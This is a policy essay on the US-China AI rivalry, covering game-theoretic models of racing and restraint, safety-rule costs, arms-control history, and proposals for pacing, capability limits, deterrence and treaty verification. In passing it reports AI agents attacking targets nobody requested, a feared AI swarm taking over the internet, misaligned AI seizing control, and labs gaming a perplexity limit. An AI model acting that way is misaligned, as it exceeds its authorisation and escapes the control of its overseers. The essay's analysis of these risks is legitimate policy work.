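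Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed the agreement at the end of July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had just become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, so the organisation has had no time to influence any country's laws.

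Some members, including Brazil and Indonesia, hold competitive elections, and poor countries have good reason to want free models and training. The emphasis on sovereignty would let each government set its own rules for AI, which would shield autocracies from outside criticism without obliging democracies to censor anything. Defenders of American leadership can fairly reply that a body in which China provides most of the technology is unlikely to object to how members' police use it. For this to work, China needs something useful to offer, and its current models are already good enough.

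The United States and its allies can also compete by being useful to other countries. A former State Department official argued in Just Security that they should test Chinese models faster and publish the results. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. The US and British governments produced a joint assessment of Kimi K3 much more quickly in July 2026. Prompt results would help a ministry in Jakarta or Nairobi decide whether a cheap model was safe, without making it choose between the United States and China.

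### The example of a successful autocracy

Rulers may also copy a system because it seems to work. In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argued that sudden changes in the power of leading states caused waves of political change in the twentieth century. Democracy spread after the First World War and after the Soviet collapse, while fascism gained admirers as Germany recovered from the Depression faster than its democratic rivals. The winners forced some countries to change and paid others to do so, but many imitated them voluntarily.

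Of the four channels, this one depends most on China's relative position. If AI made a one-party state visibly richer and stronger than the United States, it would be harder to argue that prosperity requires free speech and elections. But foreigners would judge China by its growth, jobs and military power, and hardly anyone outside the industry would notice a three-month lead on a benchmark. China could also achieve this with slightly weaker models if it used them better, as in Anthropic's scenario of Chinese near-parity. And Gunitsky's cases were world wars, a depression and the collapse of an empire, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a small change in who has the best model.

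If the United States used AI to watch its own citizens, it would also make liberal government a less attractive example, however capable its AI was. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether the Pentagon could use Claude for such surveillance. Americans who defend their country's lead in AI reply that Anthropic was able to refuse and to sue. That is a good reply as long as the courts and the press can restrain the government, which depends on American politics and not on that lead.

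### Open models as a check on American companies

Many people think the greater danger is that a few American companies will control the best AI. Zhang translates a September 2026 essay by Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who kept working on AI he expected to replace him. Liu imagined one future in which AI raises everyone's standard of living and another in which a few technology companies hold most of the resources and everyone else makes do with "feeble AI". He didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent the second, and said he had stayed at DeepSeek because it gave powerful models away. Readers in China's technology forums overwhelmingly supported him, and a state-owned news outlet covered the essay sympathetically.

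The argument has some force outside China too. A government or company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise the price, read its data or cut off its access. Free models also limit what American companies can charge. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, points out that countries that want to avoid dependence on either superpower hope AI will help produce a multipolar world. A strong Chinese competitor is useful to them even if they dislike the CCP.

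Defenders of American leadership reply that open weights spread power less than they seem to. Running a large model for millions of people takes chips, most of which are in the United States. A police force that wants to monitor dissidents can also use a free model. And Chinese companies can stop publishing their weights whenever they or the Party choose, leaving other countries with downloaded models that would soon be out of date.

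The benefit comes from the models being open, so American companies could provide it too. But the best open-weight models are currently Chinese, so China provides more of this check than the United States does. China might provide less if it took the lead, because a company with the best model can charge for it and has less need to give it away to win users.

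## Whether rejecting the race frame means unilateral restraint

The sixth premise of the case is that a country that holds back alone gives its rival the advantage. Few people dispute this. Most critics who refuse to call the competition a race want something other than unilateral restraint, which means holding back from a capability without any commitment by the rival to do the same. But defenders of the race frame often use the premise against these critics, arguing that they want America to restrain itself unilaterally.

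### Four positions that get called restraint

House Speaker Mike Johnson combined two of these positions on 15 September 2026, when he said that the US could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026) reports his remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Competition with China is a good reason not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to let companies regulate themselves, because a company can keep building models while obeying a rule to test them.

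Some critics object mainly to describing the competition as a race. Kahl rejects the picture of a single race but worries about selling China high-end chips, so he does not seem to be calling for restraint. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call the "AI race" a misnomer and want the two countries to seek common ground. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar appeal in *Beyond the AI race*. Babic and Wong also see benefits for Americans in selling chips to China, so defenders of the race frame can fairly say that their approach would give something up. But that follows from their view of trade, and Kahl's position shows that someone can reject the race frame without sharing that view.

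Others want domestic safety rules, which they can support without rejecting the race frame. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten accepts the frame for the sake of argument. He wants both safety rules and tight export controls.

Proposals to slow down alone are rarer. Senator Bernie Sanders came close in December 2025, when he called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, which would bind only builders in the United States. Amodei would let democracies slow down by as much as their lead allows. If the United States led by three months and its laboratories cut their speed by 20% while China carried on as before, the lead would shrink by 0.2 months every month and be gone after 15 months. If half of China's progress came from following American work, China would slow by 10% too, and the lead would last 30 months.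 Slowing alone would therefore erode the lead, but gradually.

In a mutual slowdown, each side holds back only if the other does, so it is not unilateral restraint. PauseAI, which Alexander treats as the most extreme campaign group of its kind, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China would also have to sign. Alexander points out that even a treaty both sides obeyed could favour China. China is still learning to make advanced chips, and if the treaty stopped only the building of AI, China could keep learning and come out in a stronger position. He thinks a fair treaty would have to wait five to ten years, limit Chinese chip development as well, or compensate the United States in some other way.

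Defenders of the race frame reasonably reply that words influence policy. Officials who stop thinking of China as a competitor may neglect chip controls or laboratory security, and the US could lose its lead without anyone deciding to give it up. This could happen, but calling the competition a race does little to prevent it. The Trump administration constantly talks about winning the race, yet it loosened the controls on the H200 chip.

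### Two games

Game theory helps to show what premise 6 does and doesn't establish. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing, and the numbers measure how good each result is for the United States:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 5 or 3 | 2 |

China faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed. If China races, the US gets 0 from restraint and 2 from racing, so Premise 6 is true whichever number goes in the lower left cell. The policy choice depends on the other column, which shows what the US would gain by racing if China held back.

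Let p be the chance that China restrains. American restraint then pays 4p on average. If racing alone pays 5, racing pays

5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p

which is higher than 4p for every possible p. The United States should race whatever it expects China to do. China reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain that the other will restrain does best by taking advantage of it.

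If the payoff for racing alone is only 3, the expected payoff for racing is 2 + p. Restraint is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is above two thirds. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a small animal alone. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, since neither player gains by switching alone. At even odds the United States should still race, because the expected payoff is 2.5 for racing and 2 for restraint.

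The threshold rises quickly as racing alone becomes more attractive. If racing alone is worth T, restraint is better only when p exceeds 2/(6 − T). That threshold is 80% for T = 3.5, and from T = 4 upward no value of p is high enough to make restraint better. Much of the dispute over premise 6 is therefore about whether T is above or below 4.

Babic and Wong argue that AI is a stag hunt. In their view, a race is a contest over something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can keep from the other. AI models are the reverse, because a company can refuse to serve Chinese users, and any number of people can run a downloaded copy of DeepSeek. This is true of models, but it doesn't settle the payoffs. Two countries can use the same model without interfering with each other, but they can't both be better than the other at breaking into networks. Babic and Wong's "stag" is partly the avoidance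 of dangerous mistakes and partly commercial gains. They are probably right that both sides would be better off with it, but both sides would also be better off cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which facts decide the game

T depends first on how much a lead is worth. If getting ahead gave a country a decisive advantage, T would be far above 5 and neither country would hold back. If a lead of a few months helps with hacking but ends before most weapons reach the field, as the evidence on military uses suggests, T is lower, perhaps not much above the 4 each country would get if both held back.

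The danger of the technology also affects the value of racing. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if it goes well and −5 if the country loses control of its AI. If the chance of losing control is q, racing alone is worth 5 − 10q on average. That is 3 when q is 20%, and it falls below 4 when q exceeds 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% are therefore playing different games, even if they agree about China's past conduct.

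The same danger also changes the other payoffs, but not always in favor of restraint. With T still at 3, if the risk lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, restraint becomes better once p exceeds one half. But a country that restrains alone could still suffer from its rival's accident. If that lowers its payoff from 0 to −1, the threshold returns to two thirds. Fear of losing control is therefore a good reason to want both countries to slow down, but a much weaker reason for one to do so alone.

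If two governments fear each other enough, their concern for relative gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma without any change in the technology. In Grieco's formula, k measures how much a state cares about the gap between its payoff and its rival's. Racing alone for 3 while the rival gets 0 is then worth 3 + 3k, which is more than the 4 from mutual restraint once k passes one third.

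The case for restraint also depends on whether the game is played once or many times. If the earlier prisoner's dilemma is repeated, each country can restrain itself until the other cheats, then race for good. A country that cheats gains 1 in the present round (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later one (2 instead of 4). If it values each round at a fraction w of the one before, restraint is at least as good as cheating when w is at least one third. If cheating stays hidden for n rounds, the condition becomes wⁿ ≥ 1/3. At w = 0.9, restraint is still the better choice if cheating stays hidden for ten rounds, but not for eleven.

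Governments that expect to deal with each other for decades could meet that condition, provided each can find out fairly soon what the other is doing. They couldn't if one round of cheating decided the contest, because there would be no later rounds in which to punish it. The belief in a decisive advantage therefore removes the usual reason rivals sometimes keep their promises.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so nobody can prove which game the United States and China are in. A lead in today's models looks valuable but temporary, which would put T somewhere around 4. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, both the value of a lead and the danger could rise sharply, and it isn't obvious which would rise more.

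### What safety rules cost

Domestic safety rules are a much smaller step than a slowdown, and Alexander tried to quantify their effect in his 2025 essay for Astral Codex Ten. He started with a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. He then considered the leading proposals of the time, which were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal scheme from the policy writer Dean Ball. These would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow, and not to retaliate against whistleblowers. They would also have to test whether a model could hack critical infrastructure or help to make biological weapons, and tell the government if it could.

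METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits, already ran tests of this kind, on budgets that Alexander estimated at $5 million and $15million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the work itself, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the full cost to about 1% of training. He added perhaps another 1% for outside safety audits and checks on where chips are, the demands he expected next. A 2% rise in costs reduces a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold (10/1.02).

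If ten times the compute is worth one to two years, the factor of 1.02 is worth log₁₀(1.02) = 0.0086 times as much, or three to six days.

The size of the starting advantage hardly affects this. With Epoch AI's more recent shares of 72% and 10%, the ratio falls from 7.2 to 7.06. The cost of training matters more, because $25 billion is high for one model. If a model cost $2.5 billion, the tests alone would add 1%, and the same tenfold allowance for staff and delay would raise that to 10%. Alexander considers an error of that size and asks about ten such rules. By the method above, one rule would cause a delay of 15 to 30 days. Ten, compounding, would multiply costs by 2.6 and cause a delay of five to ten months, which is longer than the present gap on broad indexes. He is right that no single rule under discussion comes near that delay, but defenders of the race frame are also right that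 the combined effect is what counts.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring a lead in time from a lead in compute. The United States still has seven to nine times China's compute, yet the best Chinese model is about three months behind the best released American one, rather than a year or two. The lead is therefore shorter than Alexander assumed, and delay matters more than money. A rule that held back every new model for 30 days would use up about a third of a 93-day lead in released models. That loss would occur only once, because a laboratory could train its next model while it waited. The government could also use the finished model in the meantime.

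Alexander leaves out rules on how people use AI, and he thinks some of them could do real harm. His example is a 2024 Colorado law that would require schools, hospitals and businesses to do yearly assessments if they used AI to make decisions. A hospital might decide not to use AI at all. He expects China to compete hardest in applications, so a country worried about the rivalry should look more closely at laws like this one than at safety tests for a few rich companies.

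Some safety rules could help the United States. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their unreleased models from theft, and chip-location checks would make smuggling harder. A small rule now might also prevent a panic and much heavier rules after an accident. Alexander concludes that it is too early to know whether safety rules would slow America down relative to China or speed it up. He estimates that unrestricted chip sales would do far more damage, reducing America's compute advantage to about two to one.

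His estimate is convincing for disclosure and testing, even if the true cost is several times his figure. It does not extend to pacing, the limits on how fast capabilities advance that the heads of several laboratories were asking for by September 2026. The loss from pacing is whatever progress it prevents, and a comparison with the price of a training run cannot show that this loss is small.

### How rivals have treated restraint

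The Soviet biological weapons programme should worry anyone who hopes for Chinese goodwill. President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive programme in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons for every country that joined, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of officially civilian laboratories that secretly developed weapons and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit what had happened until 1992.

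So a rival can sign a ban, break it on a huge scale and hide this for almost two decades. It is less clear what the Soviet Union gained. It never used its biological weapons against the United States, which could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Nixon had given up the American programme partly because germ weapons added so little to a nuclear arsenal. In the game's terms, the United States lost much less by restraining alone than premise 6 would suggest. Some of the cheating also came from distrust. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to America in 1992, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

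In 1991, by contrast, Moscow reciprocated American nuclear withdrawals. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited Moscow to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Yeltsin added to them in January. The two sides removed thousands of warheads from service without negotiating a treaty. There were no inspections here either, and American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its promised cuts.

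Bush relied on more than trust. After the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, both governments feared losing control of Soviet warheads, and the weapons had lost much of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact collapsed. Each side had little to gain from continuing to race if the other stopped, and each kept thousands of long-range weapons in case it had misjudged the other.

An earlier pause in nuclear testing is closer to what people propose for AI, since it limited development rather than an existing arsenal. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume and did so on 1 September 1961. The United States followed with an underground test two weeks later. That October, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever made. It had exploited the pause but gained no lasting advantage, partly because the United States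 could restart quickly. In 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground.

Three cases are too few to show how often rivals exploit restraint, but they suggest that restraint is most dangerous where cheating is easy to hide and would be worth a lot. Some cheating on AI would be easy to hide. A new training method can be hidden as easily as a germ in a civilian laboratory, though a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips can't. Cheating on AI also looks more valuable than cheating on the weapons of 1991, because both sides were happy to give up those weapons and neither government is happy to give up its best models.

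### Beijing's answer to the September proposals

China's government had a chance to show its attitude toward slower AI development after 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his call for it and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Amodei himself accepted premise 6. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

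Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, in the official English wording of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development but did not say whether China would slow down.

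State media were blunter. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true aim was to curb China's AI and keep Washington's monopoly on advanced technology. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quoted his hope that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, told the newspaper that it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation on pacing while trying to hold China back.

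Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, raised much the same difficulty in Castillo and Chan (2026), *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. She asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to compute. Amodei could answer that the curbs give America room to slow down safely. That is a sound argument for Washington, but it gives Beijing no reason to cooperate, because the plan offers China restraint by a rival that intends to stay further ahead.

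Qi reported an even more suspicious reading from Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who said that no company would really slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. This is premise 6 as seen from China, and if people on both sides reason this way, they will end up racing even in a stag hunt.

The September reaction doesn't show how Beijing would treat a proposal without the chip curbs. In June, Science and Technology Daily accused Anthropic of lobbying Washington to weaken its Chinese competitors, in response to a paper that asked for chip controls but did not propose a slowdown. The controls evidently prompt the charge of containment. The harsh words also didn't end contact. Within two weeks, the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*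 (Stan, 2026).

Some Chinese statements are more encouraging. MIRI, an American research institute that fears humans will lose control of AI, draws on several in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including China's 2023 remarks to the UN Security Council. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But the journal did not call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). That same month, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

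Chinese objections also appear to go beyond the chip curbs. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI and now sits on a national advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions that would hinder AI because of "one concern or another" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). When a reporter asked on 8 December whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning did not say yes or no, according to Global Times. She spoke of improving safeguards against loss of control and said China supported talks at the United Nations and similar bodies.

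These responses make it very unlikely that China would slow down just because the United States had. In the stag hunt, restraint makes sense only if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than two thirds, and Beijing's statements can't justify an estimate that high. The responses are a poorer guide to what China would do in a negotiation. Even a government that hoped for a deal would have no reason to accept a plan designed to widen its rival's lead, and a vague answer about the United Nations leaves China's options open.

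The clearest hint of Beijing's terms came on 30 August, before Amodei's essay. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said Washington must first prove that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The demand may be only a bargaining position. But if Beijing means it, letting American AI companies regulate themselves, as Johnson said they could, would make a mutual slowdown harder to negotiate.

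## Accepting the rivalry without racing to AGI

Someone can believe everything the case claims about China and still think that hurrying to AGI would be a mistake. The first five premises concern the rivalry, Beijing's aims, the PLA's access to civilian AI, and what a lead would do to military power and government, but none is about AGI. To favor a sprint to AGI on these grounds, a person must also believe that AGI would decide the contest, that whoever built it could control it, and that nobody could verify an agreement to hold back. People who doubt at least one of these beliefs have proposed at least five other ways of dealing with China.

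### The argument for a sprint

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards, which would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. In a race with China, he wrote, "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He wanted a long American lead partly so that the laboratories would have time for some caution at the most dangerous stage. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

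In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use both as examples of a view they call "AGI Racing". By their definition, a country races to AGI if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to get there first. Such a country avoids any rule that might slow its own laboratories and tries to slow its rival's. Trying to slow a rival is also part of competing seriously, so the difference between racing and competing is in how a country treats its own laboratories.

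Congress has not created the programme. The closest thing to it is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research. Trump still talks about AI as a contest to be won. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his more recent slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

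Some executives who once argued that democracies should reach AGI first have moved away from that position. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed Sam Altman and Dario Amodei among those who held it. By the end of November 2026 Altman and Amodei were both asking for limits on how fast AI improves, though Amodei still writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### The three missing premises

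If AGI would not decide the contest, coming second would be damaging but bearable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody talks about a GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the competition. If winning brings no decisive advantage, the loser can catch up, and the winner can't dominate it in the meantime. The evidence on military uses of AI suggests that the winner would gain a lead of some months in hacking, which is valuable enough to compete for but doesn't justify accepting a large risk of disaster.

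How large a risk would be worth accepting depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Put the value of a world in which the United States builds AGI first at 1, and the value of a catastrophe at 0. A world in which China builds it first is worth c, somewhere in between. If w is the chance that the United States is first and q the chance of a catastrophe, the expected value is

(1 − q) × (w + (1 − w)c)

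Suppose hurrying raises w from 70% to 80%, and the risk of catastrophe without hurrying is 5%. If c is 0.2, hurrying is worthwhile only if it keeps the total risk below 14%. If c is 0.5, the limit is about 10%. Even someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe (c = 0) should refuse to hurry if the risk would rise above 17%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race would raise the risk in several ways. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, could take control. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power. A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. Rapid disruption could break down institutions one after another, or people could gradually hand over decisions to machines until they had no control left. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so refuting one does not refute the others. If a race added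 an independent 2% risk from each of the five, the total would rise from 5% to 14%, using up the whole margin in the example with c at 0.2.

The calculation also assumes that hurrying makes an American victory more likely. If China hurries in response, the probability of an American victory, w, may stay at 70%, and then no added risk is worth taking. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which fits Beijing's plans and chip purchases, but an American sprint could lead China to start racing.

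Defenders of speed reasonably argue that researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by studying it. Amodei once found this a persuasive reason not to slow down. He compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act alone for long. He thinks today's models are capable enough to learn from, so the same argument now supports taking time to study them.

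The remaining belief is that nobody could verify an agreement. If this is true, each country has to assume that the other is building AGI in secret, and even people who fear the technology find restraint hard to defend. The alternatives to racing differ mostly in how much verification they need.

### Spending the lead on safety

Amodei's proposal requires the least at first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

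His plan has three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with China and other autocracies. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that evaluators had begun work, rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposed American legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself.

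Export controls connect this plan to the rivalry. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer on China is that there are other ways to restrain it and that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei also asks for three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, which would tighten control over chips and the machines that make them.

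The difficulty is that slowing down alone uses up the lead, though China would slow too if it relies on following American work. If a fraction f of its progress comes from doing so, the total delay available is

lead ÷ (1 − f)

Amodei hopes for an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A three-month lead would provide one extra year only if three quarters of China's progress depended on America's. Otherwise, the United States would first need a much longer lead, or China's agreement. Chip controls might produce that lead, but they take time to work, and Amodei thinks the danger is 6 to 12 months away.

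Mowshowitz supports the three bills, but he thinks Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and makes others race by doing so. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices more strongly, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to do so.

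OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity comes from the same loss L that laboratories reduce in training. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = e^(L/n)

Under an agreement of this kind, a lab whose model fell below a certain perplexity on a shared text would have to stop until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that gives every correct token a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens, and one that gives each a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2.

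Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the idea, but thought perplexity missed much of what makes a model capable. Laboratories now get large gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and need not make it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would push them to do more reinforcement learning. They could also game the measure, for instance by making a model worse at predicting the test text without weakening its other skills.

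Perplexity also doesn't translate easily into human ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even quite small models of the time predicted text better than people did, though those models could do very little of what people can. Laboratories would have to test models in other ways to decide what level of perplexity was dangerous, which makes perplexity more useful as an early warning than as a limit.

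An agreement among American companies alone would also use up their lead over China. One advantage of perplexity here is that anyone can measure it on an open-weight model, but Chinese companies could keep stronger models private.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Eric Schmidt is a prominent defender of the view that the US and China are in an AI race, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argue against a Manhattan Project for AI. They expect that rivals, afraid of falling behind, would attack such a project before it could succeed, and they want to use that fear to deter a sprint to AGI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

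Under the plan proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, a country would first spy on its rival's laboratories. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could secretly corrupt the training run, then openly attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Each government would know that the other could do this, so neither would try for a monopoly on superintelligence. The plan requires good spying, but it does not require China to promise anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want data centres built away from cities, so that an attack would not kill civilians, and they support chip controls and domestic chipmaking.

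The threat is believable only if the attacker is fairly sure what the rival's project would lead to. Suppose Beijing would lose 100 from American dominance and 10 from American retaliation, and an attack would have a 50% chance of preventing dominance. Attacking makes sense if the chance that the project leads to dominance is above 20%, since 0.5 × 100 × 20% = 10. If an attack had only a 10% chance of preventing dominance, Beijing would have to be certain that the project leads to dominance just to break even. Sabotage could well be that ineffective, because a laboratory can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and its researchers would still know how to do the work.

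A government may also mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, since both would use the same data centres. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same balance of power and both expect to win. Deterrence might then lead to the war it was meant to prevent. Deterrence is probably more useful as a warning of what an openly declared sprint would provoke than as a system two governments could run for years.

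### An agreement not to build superintelligence

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want governments to seek cooperation before threatening force, and Rendall and colleagues ask the United States to work on safety both alone and with others. A ban is the most demanding form of cooperation. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

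Two countries that each fear the other's superintelligence have a shared reason not to build it, even if they dislike each other and disagree about democracy. If neither builds it, neither can be dominated by it, and both can keep using the AI they have. Rendall and colleagues add that a state with a controllable superintelligence might rule over other states, but a superintelligence that escaped control would rule over the state that built it too.

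MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, one proposal for a ban, would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, well below the size of today's frontier runs, and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit, while a data centre with 100,000 would take about seven hours. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor large sites continuously, because they would miss almost everything if they visited only once a year.

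A ban would also require the leader to give up more than the follower. The United States would give up its best chance of a large advantage, while China would give up an ambition that its government has barely stated. Scott Alexander's objection is even stronger here, because China could keep improving its chip industry during the ban and be much better placed if the ban collapsed. MIRI would answer that an advantage in building something uncontrollable is worthless, but this persuades only people who already think the chance of losing control is high.

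### What verification would require

Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. Chips packaged in Taiwan are relatively easy to track because customs records already show roughly where they go. Smuggled chips are harder to track, and so are Huawei's, which would require monitoring inside Chinese factories. The Chip Security bill would require exporters to make advanced chips able to report their location. Its sponsors want to stop smuggling, but the same feature could later help verify a treaty.

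The next task is to learn what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The company would later hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun short pieces of it to see whether they produced the same fingerprints. They wouldn't need to check every chip. If a company used a fraction x of its declared chips to cheat, a random sample of n chips would catch it with probability

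1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

For x = 1% and n = 300, that is 95%. The method can't catch cheating on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

How much damage a hidden site could do depends on the limit. A thousand hidden H100s need about as much electricity as a small factory, and could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a month. A run of 5 × 10²⁶, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, would take them 40 years. Inspectors could therefore enforce a high limit fairly easily, but to enforce a low one they would have to find quite small sites. Training methods keep improving, though. If they cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, after four years the same chips could match the result of the 40-year run in six months.

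No instrument can detect a better training method in a researcher's head, so governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spying. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help, because people who work in a laboratory every day can see which experiments it is running. He calls embedding them the key to making any commitment verifiable. For a treaty, though, Beijing would have to trust the evaluators inside American companies, and Washington would need equivalent evaluators inside DeepSeek and Moonshot.

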